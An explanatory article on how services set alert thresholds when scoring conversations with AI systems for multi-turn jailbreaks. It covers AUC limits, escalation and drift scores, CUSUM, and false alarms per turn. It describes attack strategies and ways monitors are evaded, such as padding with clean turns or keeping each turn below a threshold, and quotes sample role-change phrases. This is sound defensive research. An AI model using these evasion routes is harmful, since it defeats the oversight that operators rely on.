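# Alert thresholds for monitored conversations: how they are set, and how false alarms change what operators do

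## From a conversation score to an alert that someone must read

Companies that host conversations with AI systems use software to score each conversation, giving higher scores when an attack seems more likely. An alert threshold is a cut-off on that score. Conversations that score below it raise no alert, and those that reach it go to a person who must read them and decide how to handle them. The threshold therefore determines which attacks staff see and how many harmless conversations they must read to see them.

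An attack here, usually called a jailbreak, is an attempt to get an AI system to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, or to do something else harmful. An attack can take one message or several turns (a turn is one message from the user or the system). Multi-turn attacks are harder to spot because a single message can look harmless even when the pattern across a long conversation does not, as OpenAI acknowledges of ChatGPT in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

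Attacks take several forms. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, sorted 48,339 attack conversations by strategy to train a detector. About half present the harmful request as part of something legitimate, such as the user's claimed profession or a piece of fiction. In a smaller group, the user starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the harmful one over 6 to 34 turns, so even a careful reader has trouble saying where the attack began. Other users split a harmful goal into questions that are each harmless, or keep rewording a refused request until the model complies. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points to another case, in which the hostile instructions are in a document or web page that the AI system retrieves and the user may write nothing suspicious.

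A filter that checks each message by itself has little evidence to use here. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for such conversations, criticises earlier single-turn defences for missing how intent builds up from one turn to the next. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore look for the earliest turn at which the system's next reply would complete what the user needs to do harm. A monitor of this kind needs to score the conversation so far.

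### The chain from score to action

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe how they review flagged conversations, but their descriptions don't include thresholds or the number of alerts or reviewers. The figures here are therefore invented, for an imaginary service that hosts 100,000 conversations a day and employs five reviewers. Each reviewer can read 60 alerts in an eight-hour day, or one every eight minutes, so the team can read 300 a day.

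Suppose one of the 100,000 conversations begins with general questions, and the user starts steering it towards something harmful at turn 5. The software computes a score at each of the user's turns. The scores are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09 at turns 1, 3 and 5, then 0.17, 0.31 and 0.46 at turns 7, 9 and 11, and 0.63 at turn 13. With the threshold at 0.50, the alert comes at turn 13. The time to detection, which is the number of turns between the start of the attack and the alert, is eight. A threshold of 0.30 would have cut it to four, but would also have sent the reviewers every harmless conversation whose score ever reaches 0.30.

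Hu and colleagues write the rule compactly. If *p*ₜ is the score after turn *t* and τ is the threshold, the alert comes at

t̂ = min { t : pₜ ≥ τ },

and t̂ is infinite if the score never gets that high. Their score is an estimated probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. Other designs accumulate risk from turn to turn, or measure how far the conversation has moved from its earlier topic or behaviour. A cut-off on accumulated or rising risk is an escalation threshold, and a cut-off on the size of the change is a shift threshold.

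An operator, also called a reviewer or analyst, then reviews the alert and decides whether to act. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case as low risk. If they find a serious violation, the company aims to revoke the user's access immediately. It investigates signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, and notifies the police when it judges the risk to other people imminent and credible. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access, and a way for users to appeal.

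There can be more than one threshold between a conversation's score and a human reader. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI, a cloud service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, is an example. Classifiers rate the severity of the content, and a further layer scores the customer's pattern of use, with higher scores for frequent, severe or apparently deliberate violations. By default, an AI model then reviews samples of the flagged material. Employees may step in when this automated review falls below a confidence threshold or is unavailable.

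To protect customers' privacy, Microsoft lets its reviewers open prompts and replies only after the system has flagged them or tied them to a potentially abusive pattern. As a result, reviewers will probably never see an attack that scores below the threshold unless someone outside reports it.

The word "escalation" has two established uses. Hu and colleagues use it for requests that gradually become more harmful during a conversation. OpenAI uses it for staff handing a case on for closer investigation. From here on, "escalation" has only the first meaning, and "referral" means an operator's decision to pass a case on, whether to senior colleagues or to the police.

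### Four counts and the rates that come from them

To find out how well a threshold works, researchers run the detector on labelled conversations, which people or software have marked beforehand as attack or benign. Each conversation then falls into one of four cells. Hu and colleagues tested their detector on 14,038 conversations with the threshold at 0.50. They published percentages, from which the counts follow by arithmetic:

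| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Benign | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |
| Total | 5,622 | 8,416 | 14,038 |

Two of the standard measures are each calculated from a single row. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alert (5,391 of 5,856, or 92.1%). The false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that raise an alert (231 of 8,182, or 2.8%).

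The other two measures are calculated from the "Alert" column. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 5,391 of 5,622, or 95.9%. The false alarm share is the remaining 231 of 5,622, or 4.1%.

The false positive rate and the false alarm share are both calculated from the same 231 false alerts, but the first divides them by all non-attack conversations and the second by all alerts. A false positive rate of 2.8% therefore doesn't mean that 2.8% of alerts are false. If half of the attacks were removed from the test, with the same detector and threshold, recall would stay at about 92% and the false positive rate at 2.8%. But the detector would raise only about 2,696 true alerts alongside the same 231 false ones, so the false alarm share would rise from 4.1% to 7.9%. Attacks made up 41.7% of the test set (the base rate). They are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the false alarm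 share is higher there.

The terms are easy to confuse because some studies call the false alarm share the "false alarm rate", which others use for the false positive rate. Meteorologists, who also issue warnings of rare events, have had to sort out a similar pair of terms. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009), a notice in the journal *Weather and Forecasting*, is subtitled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?"

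A live service can fill in only part of the table. Its reviewers read only the conversations that raise alerts, so they can count the two cells in the "Alert" column and calculate precision. The 465 missed attacks would go unread among thousands of harmless conversations. To estimate recall, the service needs labelled tests or a reviewed sample of the conversations that raised no alert.

The counts also depend on what the label "attack" means. Hu and colleagues note that some datasets apply it to any malicious attempt and others only to attempts that succeed. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built conversations in which the AI system refuses the harmful request at the first opportunity, and they count any alert on such a conversation as false. Monitors told to judge the system's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations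 on most of the models tested. A company that wants to know who is attempting misuse would presumably call many of those alerts correct.

Hu and colleagues' detector gave each conversation a single score, based on the history up to the user's last turn. A monitor that scores the conversation at every turn raises an alert if any score reaches the threshold. The highest score in a conversation is never lower than the last one, so at the same threshold, turn-by-turn monitoring will catch at least as many attacks and raise at least as many false alarms. The published test does not measure how large the difference is.

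### The ROC curve, and why its area does not choose a threshold

Each threshold produces one pair of recall and false positive rate, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold never lowers either rate. Plotting recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which came from communication theory. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where no conversation raises an alert, to the top right corner, where every conversation does. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the left edge, where the detector catches most attacks and few benign conversations raise alerts.

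The area under the curve, AUC (some papers write AUROC), condenses all this into one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign conversation, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(attack score > benign score) + ½ P(attack score = benign score).

A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and one that separates the two groups completely gets 1. Hu and colleagues' detector reaches 0.987.

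AUC is a fair summary of how well a detector ranks conversations, but it doesn't include a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a service needs. Suppose detector A scores 90% of attacks above every benign conversation and the other 10% below every benign conversation. Detector B gives all attacks the same score, above 90% of benign conversations and below the other 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.90. Detector A can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. With detector B, the imaginary service's reviewers, who can read 300 conversations a day, would have to read roughly 10,000 harmless ones before reaching the first attack.

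At least one real detector has behaved much like detector B. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that examine a language model's internal signals, and set the threshold for a false positive rate of about 5%. Against one family of attacks, which attach a specially built string of text to a harmful request, a detector with an AUC of 0.942 caught 11.4%, with an actual false positive rate of 5.4%. When they let that rate rise to 7.6%, the same detector caught every attack in the family. A detector that followed detector B's pattern exactly, with 5.8% of benign prompts scoring above every attack and the rest scoring below them all, would also have an AUC of 0.942.

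The detector with the higher AUC can even catch fewer attacks. In the same study, two detectors running on Llama-3 had average AUCs of 0.962 and 0.938. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the first caught an average of 17.4% of attacks across twelve families, and the second caught 41.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues tested single prompts, so their percentages should not be applied to long conversations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also reports a gap between ranking and detection, in monitors for AI agents, with an AUC of 0.957 but recall of 64% at a 5% false positive threshold, below the 80% the researchers had required.

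AUC also does not measure timing. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps, and one monitor had an AUC of 0.960. Yet even at the most favourable threshold that kept false positives within 10%, its first flag fell between the AI system's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm in only 17% of attacks. Most of the mistimed flags came too early, often on harmless preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating such AUCs as evidence that a monitor is ready for real traffic.

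The threshold has to be chosen using a limit from outside the curve, and for a service with human reviewers the obvious limit is how much they can read. Researchers often report recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does, on the grounds that benign prompts dominate realistic traffic. Even the strictest of these rates is too loose for the imaginary service. If nearly all of its 100,000 daily conversations are benign, a 1% rate means close to 1,000 false alerts a day. That is more than three times what five people can read, even before accounting for alert fatigue, the drop in attention that can follow long exposure to false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites privacy research that calls for a stricter standard, measuring recall at false positive rates below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the reviewers would get about 100 false alerts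 a day and have room for 200 real ones, provided that attacks still score above the higher threshold.

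## Escalation scores and shift scores

An escalation score measures how much evidence of an attack has built up over a conversation. It is calculated from the risk scores of the individual turns, *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₜ, each between 0 and 1, and rises as suspicious turns accumulate. A shift score measures the distance between the current turn and an earlier reference point in the same conversation, such as the opening message. It can be large even when nothing in the conversation is harmful.

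Two conversations on the imaginary service show where each score works poorly. In the holiday conversation, a user spends four messages planning a trip to Lisbon and then asks for help with a spreadsheet formula. The change is sudden but harmless, and every message has a risk score of 0. In the payroll conversation, a user first asks two general questions about a company's payroll software, both of which score 0. From the third message on, the user keeps probing for a way around the software's approval checks, and each message scores 0.3. The subject never changes. These examples count only the user's messages, as several of the published formulas do.

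### The ceiling on a weighted average

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows why averaging the scores of many turns into one score fails, even when later turns get more weight. Its setting is a proxy, software that sits between an application and a language model and checks every request with fixed rules.

Number the *n* scored turns from 0 to *n* − 1 and give turn *i* the weight *w*ᵢ = 1 + *i*/(*n* − 1), so that the last turn counts twice as much as the first. The conversation's score is

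average = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

If every turn has the same score *s*, the weighted average is *s* × Σ *w*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, which equals *s* however many turns there are. More generally, if no turn scores above *M*, then Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ is at most *M* × Σ *w*ᵢ, so the average is at most *M*. A conversation therefore can't reach a threshold of 0.7 unless at least one turn scores 0.7 or higher.

Corll tested the average on nine handwritten attacks with a threshold of 0.7. In five of them, every user message matched a suspicious pattern, yet the scores were between 0.3 and 0.5. In the payroll conversation, the average cannot exceed 0.3, even if the probing goes on for a hundred messages.

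Corll also claims that a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation, which overstates the problem. If three clean turns come before a turn that scores 0.5, the average is only 0.17. The average depends on the share of turns that are suspicious but not on their number, so four turns at 0.5 get the same score as twenty. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch both, but it would also flag any conversation whose opening message scores 0.5.

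### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement starts from the worst turn and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × match ratio + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + rise bonus + repetition bonus,

with the total capped at 1. The proxy blocks the request when the score reaches 0.7, though a service could just as well use that point to send an alert. Corll tuned the constants on conversations kept apart from the final test.

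The software scores each turn by pattern matching. It looks for phrases in several categories, each with a weight: 0.5 for attempts to give the model a new role ("you are now in developer mode"), 0.4 for planting instructions to use later, and 0.3 each for claims that someone has authorised the request and for probing ("can you try to bypass"). A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1. Most harmless turns match nothing and score 0.

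The terms of the formula are as follows.

- The peak is the highest score of any single turn, so later clean turns can't average away a very suspicious one.
- The match ratio is the share of turns that score above 0. It adds up to 0.45 when every turn matches.
- The category term adds 0.15 for each different category after the first, on the reasoning that a user who tries several kinds of trick is more suspicious than one who repeats a single kind. It is 0 if no category matches.
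- The rise bonus adds 0.2 when the scores of at least three turns in a row are strictly increasing.
- The repetition bonus adds 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message. The software compares the three-word sequences in consecutive messages, and the bonus applies when three or more pairs in a row share over half of their distinct sequences.

Corll works three examples, each with four user turns. The weighted averages in the table follow from the earlier formula.

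| Turn scores | Weighted average | Peak | Match ratio × 0.45 | Category term | Score | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.1125 | 0 | 0.4125 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.875 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.95 | Block |

The last row is the case that averaging failed to flag. Its score now exceeds the threshold because the new formula adds persistence to the peak.

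But the formula still has part of the old weakness. The match ratio is also a share, so four suspicious turns out of four score the same as twenty out of twenty. An attacker can also lower it with padding. Four turns at 0.5 scattered among sixteen clean ones score 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.59, and the proxy lets them through. In the payroll conversation, the two innocent opening questions hold the ratio down, so the score is 0.64 after eight messages and doesn't reach 0.70 until the eighteenth. In Corll's test, 15 of the 54 missed attacks also had harmless openings that diluted the ratio.

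That test used 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. The formula caught 534 of the attacks (90.8%). It also flagged 121 of the benign conversations (1.2%), often because they included role-play or a remark about switching to a different mode.

The recall figure is limited evidence because Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attacks from sentences in the same categories that the software looks for, as no public collection of multi-turn attacks of this kind existed. The attacks are a reasonable test of whether the formula adds up matches sensibly, but a weak test of whether those matches occur in real attacks. Corll also ran the software on two collections in which users escalate gradually or manipulate the model in ordinary language. Recall was 0% on both collections, with either the average or the new formula, because every turn scored 0. Corll treats these attacks as out of scope and leaves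 them out of the main results, but a service that worries about slow attacks can't exclude them.

### The cumulative sum

Corll's formula borrows from an older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which statisticians use to detect small but lasting changes in a series of measurements. Instead of taking a share of the turns, it keeps a running total of how far each score lies above an expected level *k*:

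*C*₀ = 0, and *C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*).

The alert comes when the running total *C*ₜ reaches the escalation threshold *h*. A turn that scores above *k* raises the total, and one that scores below *k* lowers it, but never below 0. This floor prevents an attacker from using a long innocent opening to offset high-scoring turns later.

With *k* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.7, a single turn at 0.5 raises the total from 0 to 0.3, and two clean turns bring it back to 0. Repeated turns at 0.5 raise it to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, so the alert comes at the third. In the payroll conversation, the two innocent questions at the start leave the total at 0. Each probing message then adds only 0.1, but the total keeps rising and reaches the threshold at the seventh of them, message 9.

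A message raises the running total only if it scores above *k*. If *k* is 0.3, the payroll conversation's total stays at 0. If *k* is too low, a long, harmless conversation about a sensitive subject eventually reaches the threshold. For example, a nurse who asks twenty questions about overdoses might score slightly above *k* on every one. An attacker who keeps every message below *k* is never detected, which is the same problem behind Corll's 0%. Accumulation helps only when the individual turns contain at least a faint signal.

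### Drift from the opening

A shift score does not need a risk score for each turn. To compute one, a program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If **e**₀ is the embedding of the opening and **e**ₜ that of the current turn, semantic drift is

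*D*ₜ = 1 − cos(**e**₀, **e**ₜ) = 1 − (**e**₀ · **e**ₜ) / (‖**e**₀‖ ‖**e**ₜ‖),

which runs from 0 to 2.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the holiday conversation opens at (1, 0) and the spreadsheet question is at (0.28, 0.96). Their cosine is 0.28, so the drift is 0.72. If the payroll conversation also opens at (1, 0) and its probing messages stay near (0.96, 0.28), their drift is about 0.04. With a shift threshold of 0.5, the harmless conversation raises an alert and the attack does not.

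| Score and threshold | Holiday conversation (harmless) | Payroll conversation (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, 0.7 | No alert | Never |
| Peak plus accumulation, 0.7 | No alert | Message 18 |
| CUSUM with *k* = 0.2, 0.7 | No alert | Message 9 |
| Drift from the opening, 0.5 | Alert at message 5 | Never |

The table can't be used to rank the methods, because its thresholds would not produce equal numbers of false alarms on real traffic. The shift score gets both conversations wrong because it measures movement, which is unrelated to risk in these two cases.

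Shift scores do better when an attack slides from one subject to another, but the result still depends on what each message is compared with. Suppose each message turns the embedding by 10 degrees. After nine steps, the embedding is at right angles to that of the opening message, and drift from the opening is 1. A score that compares each message with the one before is only 1 − cos 10°, or 0.015, at every step. A score that compares the current message with the mean of all the earlier ones is 0.36, because the mean has also turned, but more slowly.

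### Accumulated information and falling resistance

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a preprint by Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), combines drift with two other signals in its conversational risk accumulation framework. It measures drift by comparing the purpose the user states at the start with a summary of the conversation at the current turn.

The accumulation signal tracks what the AI system has revealed. It is meant for cases such as a user who collects harmless facts about a person until, together, they are enough to find that person. The software lists the people, organisations and places in the system's replies and records which attributes of each have come out. A person has six: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. Every attribute carries a weight according to its sensitivity, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information.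 If *w* is the total weight revealed about an entity, *w*ᵐᵃˣ the most that could be revealed and *a* the share of its attributes already out, the signal is

*S*₂ = Σ *w* *a*² / Σ *w*ᵐᵃˣ,

summed over all the entities. Squaring *a* makes a nearly complete profile count for much more than a few scattered facts. For one person whose six attributes all have the weight 0.2, revealing three gives 0.6 × 0.25 / 1.2 = 0.125. Five give 0.58, and all six give 1.

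The compliance signal measures whether the AI system is refusing less often. The software marks each reply 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it is not, fits a straight line to the marks over a window of recent turns, and reverses the sign of the slope, so a fall in refusals gives a positive signal. If the last six replies were three refusals followed by three compliant answers, the slope is −0.26 and the signal is 0.26. The signal depends on identifying refusals correctly, which Mishra and colleagues' keyword method does poorly. On 200 turns, its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, only 11.5% of the time.

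To test the signals, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 conversations of eight user turns each. Half were attacks, and each attack had a benign counterpart on the same topic and of the same length, so length alone couldn't distinguish them. On the 240 conversations held back for testing, drift alone had an AUC of 0.553, little better than guessing. A drift threshold set to catch 90% of attacks also flagged two-thirds of the benign conversations. A weighted sum of all three signals was hardly better, with an AUC of 0.598.

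Drift's performance varied widely across the three types of attack, which the overall figure doesn't show. Its AUC was 0.992 when the attacker split a forbidden request into fragments, and 1.000 when the attacker gradually wore down the model's refusals. On attacks that gathered information about a person it was 0.000, meaning every benign conversation had drifted further than every attack. The benign conversations in that group were questions about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. Mishra and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many names and places in those conversations, which inflate the accumulation signal. Drift doesn't count names, though, so its reversal needs another explanation. Conversations about a famous person's life may cover more topics than a search for someone's address.

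A service doesn't know which type of attack it is facing, so it has to use one shift threshold for all types. If it did know, an AUC of 0.000 would be as useful as one of 1.000, because it could reverse the score. Mishra and colleagues later added an attack designed to defeat drift, in which the user establishes a fictional character and then makes the harmful request without leaving the role. Drift's AUC on these attacks was 0.653. Outside the generated conversations, it was 0.616 on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user turns.

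When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the full transcripts, it perfectly separated the attacks from the other conversations in the original test set. A small neural network given the three signals and features such as the length of each reply scored 0.993, although its score fell when the researchers paraphrased the conversations. The problem is therefore reducing a conversation to its distance from the opening, which discards most of the information a reader would use.

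### Two systems that combine the scores

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, a single-author preprint, proposes a defence for government chatbots in which drift counts only when it heads somewhere suspicious. At each turn the software measures two things: how far the message lies from the mean of the conversation, δ, and how closely it resembles a set of 15 reference sentences about hacking and similar activities, α. A running risk score then rises by

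0.4 × δ × α,

plus further amounts for manipulative phrases and escalating requests. A harmless turn lowers the score by 0.03, which does roughly the job of *k* in a CUSUM. The conversation gets closer monitoring once the score passes 0.5, and an alert once it passes 0.7.

Multiplying drift by resemblance keeps the score low in the holiday conversation. A spreadsheet question may have a drift of 0.9, but if its resemblance to the hacking sentences is 0.02, the product adds only 0.007, less than the 0.03 that the score loses for a harmless turn. The attack in the payroll conversation is still hard to detect. With a resemblance of 0.5 but a drift of only 0.1, each message adds 0.02, so the product alone would take 35 messages to bring the score to 0.7. Catching the attack sooner depends on the other terms, which require the software to recognise manipulation in individual messages.

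*Cognitive Firewall* reports that Patil tested only four of the system's seven layers, and only in simulation. Those layers caught all 40 simulated attacks that escalate and all 30 that drift slowly. The slow attacks changed subject over 18 to 25 turns, so they were not of the payroll kind. Patil's headline false positive rate of 2.9% covers 720 benign cases, but 570 of them were edge cases or benchmark prompts that produced no blocks. All the false positives came from the other 150 cases, which were multi-turn conversations, where the rate was 14.0%. Some of those conversations deliberately included security-related questions, so the rate might be lower in ordinary traffic. Still, 14.0% is the relevant figure for a system meant to monitor long conversations.

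DeepContext, which Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe, has no fixed formula for either kind of score. The preprint's four authors work at HighFlame, the company that develops the system. A neural network keeps a summary of the conversation in a long list of numbers and updates it at each turn:

**h**ₜ = (1 − **z**ₜ) × **h**ₜ₋₁ + **z**ₜ × **h̃**ₜ.

Here **h**ₜ₋₁ is the old summary, **h̃**ₜ is a candidate for the new one, and **z**ₜ sets how much of the old summary to replace. The network computes **z**ₜ from the current turn and the old summary. A classifier reads the summary together with the current message, so one blatant request can still raise an alert without any history. In principle the network can learn to accumulate risk, detect changes of direction and ignore innocent ones. But a reviewer can't tell from the summary why the score went up, whereas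 with Corll's formula they can see which phrases matched.

On 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks with a precision of 86%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3.5%. Of nine other detectors, the one with the highest recall, an open-source classifier for prompt injections, caught 61%. But the attacks had a median length of 7 turns, compared with 4 for the benign conversations. A network with a memory could score better because of that difference alone, and Albrethsen and colleagues don't report a comparison at equal lengths.

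*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) argues against reducing a conversation to a single score and proposes separate checks on the user's intent, the user's claims and the consistency of the conversation, any one of which can block a request. Separate checks prevent a combined score from hiding a strong warning sign. However, they also give each harmless message several chances to set off a false alarm, adding to the repeated chances that already come from running a monitor at every turn.

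### One check per turn, many chances for a false alarm

If a monitor wrongly flags a benign turn with probability *p*, and its errors on different turns are independent, the probability that it flags a benign conversation at least once in *n* turns is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each turn has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of benign 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰) will be flagged at least once. The table gives this share for other rates and lengths.

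| False positive rate per turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |

Suppose nearly all of the imaginary service's 100,000 daily conversations are benign and each gets 20 checks. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per turn would flag about 18,000 of them, 60 times what the reviewers can read. Holding false alerts to 300 a day would require a rate of about 0.015% per turn, or one benign turn in 6,700, and would still leave the reviewers no time for real attacks.

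A conversation can also score lower when finished than it did partway through. In Corll's formula, a benign conversation with one role-play phrase in its first two messages scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725 at the second message. After a clean third message, it scores 0.65. A proxy that checks every request blocks this conversation at message 2, while a test that scores only finished conversations counts it as correctly allowed.

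Errors on different turns are rarely independent. A harmless conversation about poisons may look suspicious at every turn, while one about gardening may never look suspicious. When scores include the conversation history, earlier turns also affect later scores. If the false-alarm rate is 1% at each of 20 turns, the share of harmless conversations flagged can range from 1%, if the same conversations are flagged every time, to 20%, if no conversation is flagged twice.

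In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, an October preprint, the independent researcher Raghav (2026) measured how much this clustering helps. The experiment used AI agents instead of human users. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, with orders never to share it, and another agent pressed for it over up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's outputs, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) estimated whether that output would leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls (individual requests to the model) in episodes where nobody asked for the secret.

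At this threshold, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls. If errors were independent and occurred at a 5% rate, 69% of these episodes would have at least one flag. The actual share was 59% because the errors clustered, but a monitor that stopped the agent at the first flag would still have interrupted most of these episodes.

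Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one in twenty of these episodes had any flag. The share of leaking calls caught fell from 82% to 21%. The share was slightly higher when counted by episode, at 10 of 38 leaks (26%), because in some episodes the probe flagged an earlier call. Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so these figures may overstate the probe's performance. A threshold chosen on the training episodes produced far more false alarms than intended. Requiring a second detector to agree before stopping the agent did not help, as the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaks.

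Which rate matters depends on what an alert does. If a reviewer looks at each flagged turn separately, the rate per turn matters because it determines the workload. If an alert stops the conversation or sends all of it to a reviewer, the rate per conversation matters. The imaginary service sends whole conversations, so it needs a threshold based on the highest score in each benign conversation. A published rate per turn can't be compared with one per conversation unless the number of turns is known.

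### How early the alert comes

Studies measure time to detection in different ways. Albrethsen and colleagues report the average number of turns a detector needs, so lower is better, while Mishra and colleagues report how many turns remain when the alert comes, so higher is better. On the original test, Mishra and colleagues' best neural network raised alerts an average of 1.83 turns before the end of eight-turn conversations. Patil reports the alert's position in the conversation. For the slowly drifting attacks, the alert came on average at turn 11.7 of 20.6.

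Average detection time can also make a poor detector look fast. In Albrethsen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3Guard, an open-weight safety model, took an average of 3.12 turns to detect an attack, while DeepContext took 4.24. But Qwen3Guard caught 36% of the attacks and DeepContext caught 83%. Missed attacks have no detection time, so the average includes only the attacks that were caught, which are mostly the obvious ones.

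Suppose one detector catches the 36 obvious attacks out of 100 at turn 3 and misses the rest. A second detector catches the same 36 at turn 3 and 47 harder ones at turn 5. The second detector's average is 4.13 turns and the first's is 3, so the second looks slower, although it is never later on any attack. It is fairer to compare the share of all attacks caught by each turn. Both detectors have caught 36% by turn 3, and by turn 5 the second has caught 83% while the first is still at 36%.

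Some delay comes from the design of the score, because a trend shows only after several observations. Mishra and colleagues state that their compliance signal can't respond until at least *w* turns after refusals begin to decline, where *w* is the width of the window (six by default). That minimum applies only if the window starts empty. If it already holds five refusals, the first compliant reply raises the signal from 0 to 0.14, and two more raise it to 0.26. The delay then depends on where the threshold lies between those values. A narrower window makes the signal react faster but also makes it more sensitive to a single unusual reply.

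*THRD* (2026) is a defence that combines several judgements of the conversation. One part of the system deliberately waits until the user has received each reply before evaluating it, then passes its verdict to the decision at the next turn. The reasoning is that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes the harm, but does show which way the conversation is heading. The verdict comes too late if that reply contains the last thing the attacker needed.

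Shen and colleagues designed their monitor, TurnGate, to avoid this. It examines the conversation so far and the reply that the AI system is about to send, and it is meant to flag the earliest turn that enables harm. An alert can therefore come too late, or too early, when the user may still be asking ordinary questions. To train and test the monitor, the researchers built a collection of branching attacks, labeled with the earliest harm-enabling turn, and similar-looking benign conversations. Their preprint reports that TurnGate detects harmful intent substantially better than earlier methods while seldom refusing benign users.

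This target suits software that can withhold a reply immediately, but it is harder to combine with human review. On the imaginary service, a reviewer needs eight minutes to read one alert, plus time in the queue. If the alert comes at the harm-enabling turn, the service must hold the reply until someone has read the conversation. Otherwise, the reviewer can only deal with the consequences, for example by closing the account.

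The other option is to alert earlier, and Raghav's results suggest how much accuracy that loses. On Qwen3-32B, in scenarios that were not in its training data, the probe predicted whether the agent's next output would leak the secret with an AUC of 0.96. One call earlier, the AUC was 0.75. It was 0.67 for predicting whether a leak would come in the current round or the next, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, for predicting whether the episode would ever end in a leak.

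## Choosing a threshold from labelled conversations

The same labelled conversations can lead to very different thresholds, depending on what a service wants the threshold to achieve.

Thirty invented conversations, ten attacks and twenty benign, are enough to show this. Each conversation's score is the highest it reached at any turn.

| | Highest score reached |
|---|---|
| Attacks (10) | 0.95, 0.91, 0.86, 0.80, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.47, 0.33, 0.12 |
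| Benign (20) | 0.83, 0.68, 0.58, 0.50, 0.44, 0.38, 0.35, 0.30, 0.27, 0.24, 0.21, 0.18, 0.15, 0.13, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 |

The next table gives the outcome at seven thresholds. F1 combines precision and recall, and the cost column counts 1 for each false alarm and 10 for each missed attack.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | F1 | Cost | Rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
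| 0.86 | 3 | 0 | 0.46 | 70 | Fill a budget of three alerts |
| 0.72 | 5 | 1 | 0.63 | 51 | Hold the false positive rate to 5% |
| 0.64 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 42 | |
| 0.55 | 7 | 3 | 0.70 | 33 | |
| 0.47 | 8 | 4 | 0.73 | 24 | Maximise F1 |
| 0.33 | 9 | 7 | 0.69 | 17 | Fix recall at 90% |
| 0.12 | 10 | 14 | 0.59 | 14 | Minimise cost |

### Five rules, five thresholds

Suppose the service must catch 90% of attacks. It sets the threshold at the ninth-highest of the ten attack scores, 0.33. Seven of the twenty benign conversations also score at least that high, so the false positive rate is 35%. This rule does not limit false alarms, and their number depends entirely on the detector.

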